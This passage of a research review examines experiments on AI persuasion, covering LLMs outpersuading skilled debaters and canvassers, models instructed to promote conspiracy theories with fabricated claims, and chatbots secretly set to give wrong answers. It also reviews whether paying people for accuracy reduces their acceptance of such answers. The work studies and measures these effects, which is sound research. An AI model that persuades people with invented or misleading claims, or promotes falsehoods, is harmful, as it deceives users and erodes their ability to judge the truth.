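The human persuaders in the quiz were amateurs, so Claude's lead over them might only mean that most people are bad at persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recruited more skilled persuaders. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. For the first experiment, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the political issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Later they hired 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

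The AI persuaders beat all of them. They led people picked at random by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. The debaters came closest. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the average for AI.

Next, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their messages became longer and contained more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

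Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages was far more effective. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by nearly 12 points, almost twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

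This is the best experimental evidence on why AI persuades so well, but the experiment varied length, speed and the number of claims together. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore rely on correlations again to single out the role of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness and was a better predictor than the number of words. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

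They also can't show why more claims should be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and colleagues suggested about Chaiken's six arguments.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of ratings. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

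So the AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions to donations. But only a pound was at stake, and canvassers who are used to talking to people had to type. The experiment also doesn't show whether having money at stake protects people from accepting false answers, because donating to a charity is not a mistake.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants got another pound about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on how much they gave.

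### Is a falsehood harder to argue?

If a large number of claims persuades people, a persuader willing to invent claims can always produce more. The methods that made LLMs more persuasive in the larger political study also tended to make them less accurate. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to provide facts and 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also less accurate overall than those of the older, less persuasive version.

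This doesn't show that the false claims caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. They conclude that inaccuracy is probably a by-product of producing so many claims. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive lying can be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People barely noticed the inaccuracy, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that a partner had made things up.

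A persuader can use false claims to support a true conclusion, and vice versa. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth of the conclusion affects how persuasive an AI is. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM argued either for or against it. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were classified as false. The table shows how far participants' belief, measured from 0 to 100, moved in the direction the LLM argued for.

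| LLM | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, neither arguing for conspiracy theories nor arguing against them had a consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, but arguing against a theory was more likely to cause a large change in belief. There, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

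Making more false claims didn't reliably make a model more persuasive either. When promoting a theory, Gemini made false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41% of the time, yet Claude persuaded people more. However, this compares only two models, which differ in many other ways.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it almost two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but had little effect on how well it argued against them. This was partly because in about 15% of the conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as the standard model, because it selected true facts that misleadingly supported the theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, which lowered belief by 14 points.

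Corrections worked well. One person was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for it. A second conversation, which rebutted the false claims, lowered that to 10%. In the first experiment, such corrections lowered average belief to about six points below where it had started. But people received the corrections immediately, from a source that told them they had been misled, and a real deceiver would not arrange that.

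People were also more careful about what they would share. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After an LLM argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When an LLM argued for the theory, the proportion rose by at most nine points, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from chance.

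The truth seemed to have an advantage in the quiz, where Claude's persuasion rate was about 41% for right answers and 22% for wrong ones. Some of the people who would have answered correctly knew the answer, and they were harder to move than people who were guessing, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Claude argued better for right answers. Costello and colleagues removed most of this difference between listeners by choosing theories that people were unsure about, and the truth's advantage in average belief largely disappeared too.

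## What payment for accuracy changes in human judgement

People who know the answer to a quiz question are hard to talk out of it. When people are unsure, they can still examine the persuader's argument, and paying them for correct answers gives them a reason to do so more carefully. Whether their answers improve depends on what they can find out by trying harder, and experiments without AI provide a good deal of evidence on this.

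### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose a quiz taker who answers at once is right with probability p. They could also check first, by searching their memory or comparing the persuader's claims with things they know, and so raise the probability to p'. Checking takes effort, which costs them k, the smallest sum they would accept for doing it. If a right answer earns a bonus b, checking adds b(p' − p) to what they can expect to earn, so it pays when

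b(p' − p) > k

If a correct answer earns a 20-cent bonus, a minute's checking that raises the chance of being right from 45% to 65% is worth 4 cents, a fifth of the bonus. A person who would want 10 cents for a minute's hard thought will check only if the bonus is above 50 cents.

People also like being right for its own sake, and many will think about a question without being paid. This existing motivation is one reason a small payment may add little.

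If a person has no means of checking, p' equals p, and no bonus improves accuracy. For example, paying a quiz taker more won't help them recall the name of Darwin's ship if they never learned it.

Whether people check an answer also depends on how sure they already are of it. Someone who is 95% sure expects checking to raise their chance of being right by at most five percentage points, so with a 20-cent bonus for a correct answer, the check is worth at most one cent to them. A persuader who makes a quiz taker confident in a wrong answer therefore also removes most of the financial reason to check it.

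Payment may even push people towards the persuader. For example, a quiz taker might think an adviser who disagrees with them has a 60% chance of being right, but dislike backing down enough to give up 5 cents to keep their own answer. With a 10-cent bonus for a correct answer, switching would gain them 2 cents on average, so they would keep their answer. With a $1 bonus, it would gain them 20 cents, so they would switch. If they have overrated the adviser, the larger bonus has made a wrong answer more likely.

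### What each kind of payment rewards

Some schemes charge for wrong answers as well as paying for right ones. If a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l, and checking raises the chance of being right from p to p', then checking is worth (g + l)(p' − p) on average, because each error it prevents earns g and avoids losing l. Gaining 10 cents for a right answer and losing 10 cents for a wrong one therefore gives the same incentive to check as a 20-cent bonus with no penalty.

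Penalties also give people a reason to suspend judgement, if declining to answer carries no penalty. In general, people should decline when p, their probability of being right, is below l/(g + l), where g is the gain for a right answer and l is the loss for a wrong one. Under the rule that Marcoccia and colleagues used, gains and losses are equal, so the threshold is 50%. When there are exactly two options and one must be correct, the likelier option always has at least an even chance, so nobody's best answer can fall below that threshold. The threshold can matter only when there are three or more options, or when people have to produce the answer themselves.

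A prize for top scorers is harder to value. Suppose anyone who gets all ten questions right wins £10. One more right answer then matters only if the other nine are right too. Someone who usually gets 70% of questions right has about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of getting those nine right, so turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth about 40 pence to them. Checking an answer would be worth about 8 pence if it raised their chance of getting that question right by 20 percentage points. The extra right answer is worth about £3.87 to someone who usually gets 90% right, and about 2 pence to someone who is guessing with a 50% chance of being right.

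| Payment | Value of a right answer over a wrong one | When to suspend judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents per right answer | 20 cents | Never |
| 10 cents gained or lost | 20 cents | Below 50% confidence |
| 5 cents gained, 15 cents lost | 20 cents | Below 75% confidence |
| £10 for ten right out of ten | 2 pence for a guesser, £3.87 for someone who is right 90% of the time | Never |

An easier target would give more people an incentive to be accurate, but it would still do the least for people who are guessing, and they are also the easiest to mislead.

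### More effort, few better answers

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that paid people different amounts for their performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Payment often helped with judgement tasks that reward extra effort, but the review found no replicated study in which higher pay alone eliminated irrational behaviour.

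Economists could still object that the sums were too small. To address this, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023) ran their experiment in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer students more than a month's income. Each of the 1,236 students first answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions of another kind. The researchers picked one of the second pair at random and, if the answer was right, paid a bonus, which was about $1.30 for some students and $130 for others.

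The questions tested well-known errors of reasoning. Those in the Cognitive Reflection Test have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. One of the base-rate problems is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The answer is about 8%, because the disease is rare among the women screened, but people tend to give a much higher figure. In the card problems, students had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

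| Task | Seconds per question, $1.30 | Seconds per question, $130 | Right, $1.30 | Right, $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, in counts with a diagram | 369 | 560 | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about the drinking age | 106 | 135 | 59% | 62% |

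The larger bonus made students spend about 40% more time, but the only statistically significant improvement was the ten-point gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and the large bonus did not reduce that number's effect on their estimates. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than three or four points on the abstract problems, but gains of up to 18 points remain possible on the base-rate problems with a diagram.

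Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one. But the students in the experiment did about as well with the small bonus as with none, although this comparison is weaker because the unpaid questions always came first.

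In the checking model, the large bonus overcame k, but for most of the problems p' was hardly higher than p. A student who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can test it in seconds, since the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120. But rereading the mammogram problem doesn't help a student who has no idea how to combine the figures. Across all the tasks, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. The students also rated their certainty at 6.2 out of 7 on both the Cognitive Reflection Test and the card problems, so many of them may have seen little to gain from checking.

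Small payments can improve accuracy when people can catch the error themselves. Carpenter and Munro (2025), in *Do losses trigger deliberative reasoning?*, gave 601 people seven Cognitive Reflection Test questions online. One group got a flat fee of $1. Another got $1 plus 25 cents per right answer, and a third started with $2.75 and lost 25 cents per wrong answer. The last two schemes pay the same amount for the same score and differ only in whether the money is framed as a gain or a loss.

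Without a bonus, people answered 49.8% of the questions correctly. The chance to gain raised this by 4.5 percentage points, and the threat of loss raised it by 9.3. When the researchers accounted for each person answering seven questions, only the effect of losses was still clear, and the advantage of losses over gains was less certain. The threat of loss also lowered the share of obvious but wrong answers by 4.8 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came from men under 35, so it is doubtful that the result applies to people in general.

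Carpenter and Munro then repeated the experiment with 609 other people and a limit of 20 seconds per question. Neither gains nor losses had a detectable effect on the number of obvious but wrong answers under this limit. Motivation seems to need time to work, as Chaiken and Ledgerwood argued about persuasion. The quiz takers had a much looser limit of three minutes with Claude, but they had to spend some of that time reading its messages.

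The wider evidence on this test is mixed. Carpenter and Munro cite a meta-analysis of 118 studies that found no effect of payment. They also cite a meta-analysis limited to studies that directly compared paid and unpaid groups, which found a small benefit. The second is the better guide because studies that pay participants usually differ in other ways from studies that don't.

Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, distinguished finding an answer from applying a known method. In five experiments, people saw eight cards that differed in shape, size and colour, and had to work out by trial and error which rule divided them into two groups. In the first experiment, 418 people could win a $10 bonus by doing well on a final test. A perfect score gave some a 6% chance of the money and others a 50% chance or better. Better odds didn't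 help people discover the rule, and neither did the incentives in the next four experiments.

In the sixth experiment, the researchers told people the rule and asked which group had more members among 24 cards. Anyone could get this right by counting carefully. Larger rewards made people take much longer but improved their performance only slightly.

### Knowledge that money does not bring out

These puzzles mostly test reasoning. A factual quiz depends more on memory, and two studies from the University of Cologne are closer to it.

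In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) tested whether paying people for accuracy weakens their tendency to find a claim truer when they have seen it before. They showed 321 people 60 trivia claims, such as that Adelaide is Australia's oldest city, and told them that half were false. Participants then judged those claims and 60 new ones as true or false. Some gained or lost 10 cents per judgement, some 5 cents, and some nothing.

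People judged 63% of the repeated claims and 51% of the new ones to be true. Those with money at stake took about half a second longer per claim but were no more accurate. They judged 51.3% of claims correctly with the smaller stakes and 52.1% with the larger ones, compared with 52.5% for people who weren't paid. An unplanned comparison suggested that repetition raised the share of claims judged true slightly less in the paid groups (by 12.1 percentage points instead of 13.4), but this result was too fragile to be strong evidence.

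Scores were so close to 50% that participants evidently knew little about most of the claims. They had little knowledge that payment could encourage them to use, so the result may not apply to questions that people half know. Participants also learned exactly how the payment worked only after reading the first set of claims, and a full explanation beforehand might have made them read more carefully.

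An earlier experiment used facts that people mostly did know. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 315 students 40 questions, half of which contained an error of this sort, and warned them that some could not be answered. Each question had four options: two ordinary answers, "can't say" (the right choice for a flawed question), and "don't know". In the best-paid group, a right answer earned 30 cents, a wrong one cost 30 cents and "don't know" cost nothing.

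Without payment, students fell for 9.6 of the 20 flawed questions on average. They fell for 8.9 with 15 cents at stake per question and 8.1 with 30 cents. The higher payment reduced these errors by about 16%, although it let students earn up to €12 on top of a €4 fee. Ignorance doesn't explain the remaining errors. In a related experiment without bonuses, Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded questions where a participant didn't know the key name, and people still fell for 52% of the flawed questions.

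Checking would have been easy and effective here, but people didn't notice that there was anything to check. The bonus applied equally to all 40 questions, so it didn't help them see which ones to reread. A reader who is well paid for accuracy could miss a false detail in an AI's fluent reply in the same way.

This experiment also tested the rule for suspending judgement. Because a right answer won 30 cents and a wrong one lost 30 cents, anyone less than 50% sure should have chosen "don't know". A student who guessed blindly among the other three options would lose 10 cents on average. But students chose "don't know" for only 2.2 of the 20 flawed questions in the best-paid group and 1.9 in the unpaid group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rule doesn't help people who feel sure of a wrong answer, as they do when they miss the error in the question about Moses and the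 Ark.

Payment does not seem to make people much better at recognizing what they don't know, either. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, asked people to predict which words from a list they would later recall, and paid up to 5 cents for each accurate prediction. Across two experiments with 257 people, those predictions were only slightly better with payment at distinguishing the words people recalled from the ones they forgot.

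### Paying people to disagree

Payment might improve accuracy more when people know the right answer but hold it back to avoid standing out. In his line experiment, Asch did not pay students for accuracy, and some gave answers they believed were wrong.

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that the effect of payment depends on how hard the task is. As Franzen and Mader (2023) describe the design in *The power of social influence*, ninety people did two eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two actors who both gave the wrong answer. Some participants could win $20 by finishing in the top 12%, and others could win nothing. When the task was easy, people without an incentive went along with the actors about as often as the students in Asch's experiments had, and the prize cut errors by about half, to 15%.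 The prize made people conform more when the task was hard.

Both results fit the rule for switching answers. In an easy task, people can see that the others are wrong, so they would agree only to avoid awkwardness, and money can outweigh that. In a hard task, two people who agree with each other look like the best evidence available, so someone who cares more about being right has more reason to follow them. But the 90 participants were split into four groups of about 22, which is few for a finding that depends on payment having opposite effects on easy and hard tasks. Baron and colleagues found the increase in conformity on hard tasks again in a second study.

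Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's conformity experiment in Bern with 210 people and analysed the results for 202. Each sat with five actors, who gave the same wrong answer in six of the ten rounds. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs, and about half also earned a bonus of one franc per correct answer. In those six rounds, participants without the bonus gave an average of 1.97 wrong answers (33%), compared with 1.47 (25%) for those with it.

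Paying a franc therefore removed about a quarter of the errors. The rest might come from people who would give up a franc to avoid contradicting five others aloud, or from people who had come to doubt what they saw. The experiment can't distinguish these two groups. A bonus of 50 francs should lead nearly everyone in the first group to report what they see, but it might make the second group even more likely to follow the majority.

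Of the other studies that Franzen and Mader review, Bhanot and Williamson's is the most like an AI quiz. They asked 391 people 60 multiple-choice trivia questions online and displayed the most popular answer to each. A right answer earned nothing, $1, $2 or $3, depending on the question. People chose the popular answer more often when more money was at stake. Embarrassment is an unlikely explanation, because nobody was beside them to contradict. They probably chose the popular answer because they thought other people knew better. If that answer was usually right, the money made them more accurate.

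The remaining results are mixed. In one experiment, conformity disappeared when individuals earned money for their own right answers, but only ten people were in that group. In another, individual rewards made people less likely to follow others when predicting stock prices. In a third, people conformed more on an estimation task when they earned rewards individually than when the group shared them. Overall, payment seems to make people more independent when they can see the answer for themselves, but it may make them more willing to rely on others when they can't. The second case includes a quiz taker who doesn't know a fact and has only an AI to consult.

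### Changed beliefs or more honest reports

Payment has had some of its largest effects on answers to questions about political facts. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about matters of record, such as whether inflation rose under a particular president, and each side tends to give the answer that makes its own party look better.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for right answers sharply reduced the gap between the two parties' supporters on factual questions, and that also paying people for saying "don't know" reduced it further. The paper concludes that the two sides may disagree less about the facts than surveys suggest, because many people answer to cheer for their party. *You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two nationally representative surveys with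 questions about the state of the economy. Both payment and an on-screen appeal to be accurate reduced the difference between the parties.

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Paying people to judge correctly whether political headlines were true reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because they rated true headlines that favoured the other party as more accurate. Paying people instead to identify headlines that their political allies would like made their judgements of truth worse.

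Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. On one view, people already knew the facts and payment made them answer honestly. On another, they had never thought carefully about the question, and payment led them to consider evidence they would otherwise have ignored, which changed their beliefs. The "don't know" payments complicate both accounts, since some people who had given a partisan answer may have had no real belief either way. Paid participants may also give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct while privately believing something else.

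The experiments on puzzles and trivia somewhat support the first view. People in them had no party to cheer for, and payment made them think for longer but seldom changed their answers. If extra thought helps so little with the mammogram problem or the Moses question, it is hard to see why it would help so much with questions about inflation. But partisan questions may be different, because people may know inconvenient facts that they recall easily once they have a reason to look for them.

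Researchers could help settle whether payment changes people's minds or only makes them report their beliefs more honestly by paying people for accuracy once, then asking them the same questions some days later without payment. People who had changed their minds should mostly keep their more accurate answers, while those who had only been reporting more honestly should go back to their partisan ones.

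For AI persuasion, the honest-report account implies that payment should help less with trivia than it does with politics. Hardly anyone has a reason to pretend to believe that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour, so payment can correct few insincere answers. The account also implies that when someone gives a wrong answer despite losing money for it, that is fairly good evidence that the persuader changed what they believed.

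## Paying people to resist wrong answers from AI

In several recent experiments, researchers varied how they paid people for accuracy while an AI gave them answers that were often wrong. In most of these experiments, the AI gave at most a short explanation for its answer, whereas Claude argued at length in the quiz. They therefore mainly test whether payment stops people from trusting an AI too much as a source, and are weaker evidence on whether it helps people see through a bad argument. They may also understate the harm a persuader can do, since Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an LLM was more persuasive than a one-line hint.

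### Twenty cents and a lottery entry

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball question. A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and people could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and an intuitive but wrong answer to the rest. It stated both kinds of answer confidently, with a brief rationale.

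In the first study, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong on those, they gave its answer 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

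Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person uses a tool but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. They measured both using puzzles on which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted an answer as surrender if the person followed the chatbot, and as offloading if the person rejected its answer and solved the puzzle. Across their three studies, 73% of these answers were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

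This measure doesn't capture how closely people examined the chatbot's answer. Someone who studied the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to an AI can be sensible. The figures are good evidence that people adopt wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they do so without thinking.

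The third study recruited 450 participants online to test whether money and feedback would help. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The rest got neither. Everyone also faced one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the series.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
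| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Gain from a right chatbot | 26.1 points | 16.8 points |
| Loss from a wrong chatbot | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20.0% to 42.3% with payment and feedback. People with payment and feedback also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% of the time, up from 87.6%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of everything. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose by about 15 percentage points.

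But their accuracy without the chatbot rose by about 22 points. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points compared with working alone, while the other group's fell by only 11.7. Payment and feedback made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but did not reduce the drop in accuracy it caused, and may even have left people with more accuracy to lose.

These two verdicts apply to different decisions. If staff will use a chatbot anyway and their employer is deciding whether to reward accuracy, the relevant comparison is 30.7% with 45.5%. If the employer already rewards accuracy and is deciding whether to introduce a chatbot that might be wrong, the relevant comparison is 64.2% with 45.5%.

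The persuasion rate explains how both can be true. Without payment and feedback, a wrong chatbot cost people 11.7 of the 42.4 points they would have scored alone, or 28%. With them, it cost 18.7 of 64.2 points, or 29%. If a wrong chatbot always cost people 28% of the answers they would otherwise get right, then raising their unaided score to 64.2% would raise their score with a wrong chatbot to 46.5%. The actual figure was 45.5%. So the whole improvement could have come from people getting better at the puzzles, with no change in how easily the chatbot misled those who would have been right. (These rates cover everyone who could use the chatbot, including people who never opened it.)

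The unaided figures are imprecise because they rest on a single answer per person. The accuracy lost to a wrong chatbot was seven points larger with payment and feedback. Treating the four percentages behind that difference as independent gives a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true change could be anything from a three-point fall to a 17-point rise. When Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies, they had 1,530 unaided answers from people who had neither payment nor time pressure. In that comparison, payment and feedback added 18.1 points to unaided accuracy and 14.4 points to accuracy with a wrong chatbot, so the loss grew by about four points. The pooled comparison is less strictly randomized because it includes people from different studies.

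A more reliable test leaves out the puzzle people did without the chatbot and compares their accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. The gap was 37.8 points without payment and feedback and 35.5 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's results depended on the chatbot's answer about as much with payment and feedback as without.

The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from money, because Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback. In the earlier experiments on this test, payment added at most ten points to accuracy, even when Enke and colleagues offered $130, so a gain of 22 points from 20 cents and a lottery entry would be surprising. Feedback probably produced much of the gain, since learning that an obvious answer was wrong warns people that the puzzles contain traps.

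### Paying people to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment without giving feedback. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that their LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually invent an answer. Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but in one reply the car was a Fiat 500, described as "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature".

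Participants typed their own answers and could always decline to answer. In the first two experiments, which had no bonuses or penalties, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first and 44% in the second. People who could consult the AI declined to answer 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments each had four groups, paid or unpaid and with or without the AI. Under the payment rule described earlier, the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for suspending judgement. In Study 2, the researchers explained the payments once, at the start, and asked people to rate their confidence after each question. In Study 3, they dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule at every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

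| Unpaid / paid | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended judgement, no AI | 17% / 21% | 32% / 41% | 35% / 39% |
| Suspended judgement, AI | 1% / 2% | 2% / 8% | 1% / 7% |
| Correct, no AI | 27.6% / 33.4% | 27.8% / 26.9% | 27.1% / 27.1% |
| Correct, AI | 10.0% / 17.3% | 10.5% / 16.0% | 7.2% / 14.3% |
| Loss from having the AI, in points | 17.6 / 16.1 | 17.3 / 10.9 | 19.9 / 12.8 |
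| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.4 / 4.9 | 5.3 / 4.5 | Shown automatically |
| Confidence, no AI (0 to 100) | 30 / 38 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Confidence, AI (0 to 100) | 76 / 74 | Not measured | Not measured |

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that payment would make people suspend judgement more often, but that having the AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies. Payment's effect was 3.4 points smaller with the AI than without it in Study 2, 2.8 points smaller in Study 3 and 1.2 points larger in Study 4. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

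The researchers conclude that payment and the AI affected people's willingness to say "I don't know" largely independently of each other. This is true in percentage points but not in proportions. In Study 3, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about a quarter among people without the AI and more than quadrupled it among people with the AI. Even when paid, people with the AI still said "I don't know" much less often than unpaid people without it.

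In Studies 3 and 4, payment reduced the loss of accuracy from having the AI by about six or seven points, and both reductions were statistically significant. The reduction in Study 2 was only 1.5 points and could easily be chance. The average reduction across the three studies was about five points, with a margin of error of roughly three points either way. The researchers had not planned these tests of correctness in advance, so although Studies 3 and 4 gave similar results, the tests are weaker evidence than the failed prediction about suspending judgement.

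Without payment, access to the AI eliminated between 62% and 73% of the right answers that people would have given alone. With payment, it eliminated between 41% and 48%. So payment seems to have weakened the AI's influence here, which it did not clearly do in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

The difference may come from the questions. Extra effort helps with the puzzles but helps much less when someone can't remember a car from a film. In Studies 3 and 4, payment had no effect on people working alone, so when it helped people who had the AI, it must have done so mostly by making them rely on the AI less.

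Payment reduced the harm partly because people asked for advice less often. In Study 2, paid people asked 9% less often than unpaid people. If the harm was proportional to the number of requests, that alone would have cut the loss from 17.6 points to 16.0, almost exactly what happened. In Study 3, paid people asked 14% less often. On the same assumption, that would have cut the loss only to 14.9 points, but it fell to 10.9. In Study 4, everyone saw the advice, so paid people must have rejected more of it. They may have trusted their own memories more, or a penalty for mistakes may have made them suspect a trap.

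Unpaid participants who had the AI seem to have followed it almost completely. The researchers used 18 stored AI replies, three for each question. Their marking scheme counts one of these as correct, the reply that the turtle in *Momo* is green. In another, the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white shirts with blue trim, and a participant who shortened this to "white" would also have been marked correct. People who copied every reply would therefore score between about 6% and 11%, and the unpaid participants with the AI scored between 7.2% and 10.5%.

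### Did answering pay?

Whether answering these questions was worthwhile depends on how many of the attempted answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues define correctness as each participant's proportion of correct answers, but don't specify whether the total includes questions on which the participant suspended judgement. It almost certainly does, because someone who suspended judgement on all six questions would otherwise have no score, and the analyses include nearly every participant.

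On that reading, the paid participants in Study 3 who didn't have the AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and 32% incorrectly, and suspended judgement on 41%. About 45% of the answers they attempted were right, just below the 50% they needed to break even. They lost about 3 cents on average over six questions.

Paid participants with the AI answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, and suspended judgement on 8%. Only about 17% of their attempted answers were right, and they lost an average of 36 cents. Losses with the AI were similar in the other two studies, at 38 and 39 cents, compared with 7 and 4 cents without it. Participants could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" to all six questions. The penalties for following the AI came to nearly as much as the £0.30 basic fee for taking part.

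If the correctness figures instead leave out suspended answers, answering was an even worse bet for people without the AI, and still a very bad one for people with it. Answering lost money on average under either reading, though some individual answers were worth giving because people sometimes knew the film.

The confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest that people with the AI kept answering because they overestimated their chance of being right. Paid people with the AI had an average confidence rating of 74. If they took that as a 74% chance of being right, they would expect to gain almost 5 cents per answer, but they got only 17% of the questions right and lost an average of more than 6 cents per attempt. Paid people without the AI judged their accuracy better, with an average confidence of 38 and 33% of the questions right.

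Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to suspend judgement can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants did not know this, and nobody told them the right answers along the way. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but were frequently right about the rest. Someone used to those models could reasonably expect help with a question about a film. The experiment shows that people can badly misjudge an AI's reliability and that small payments only partly protect them, but it doesn't show that they would follow an AI they knew to be unreliable.

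### Saving effort or misplaced trust

People may accept a wrong answer from an AI because checking it is too much trouble, or because they believe the AI knows better. Paying people for accuracy should help more with the first problem than with the second.

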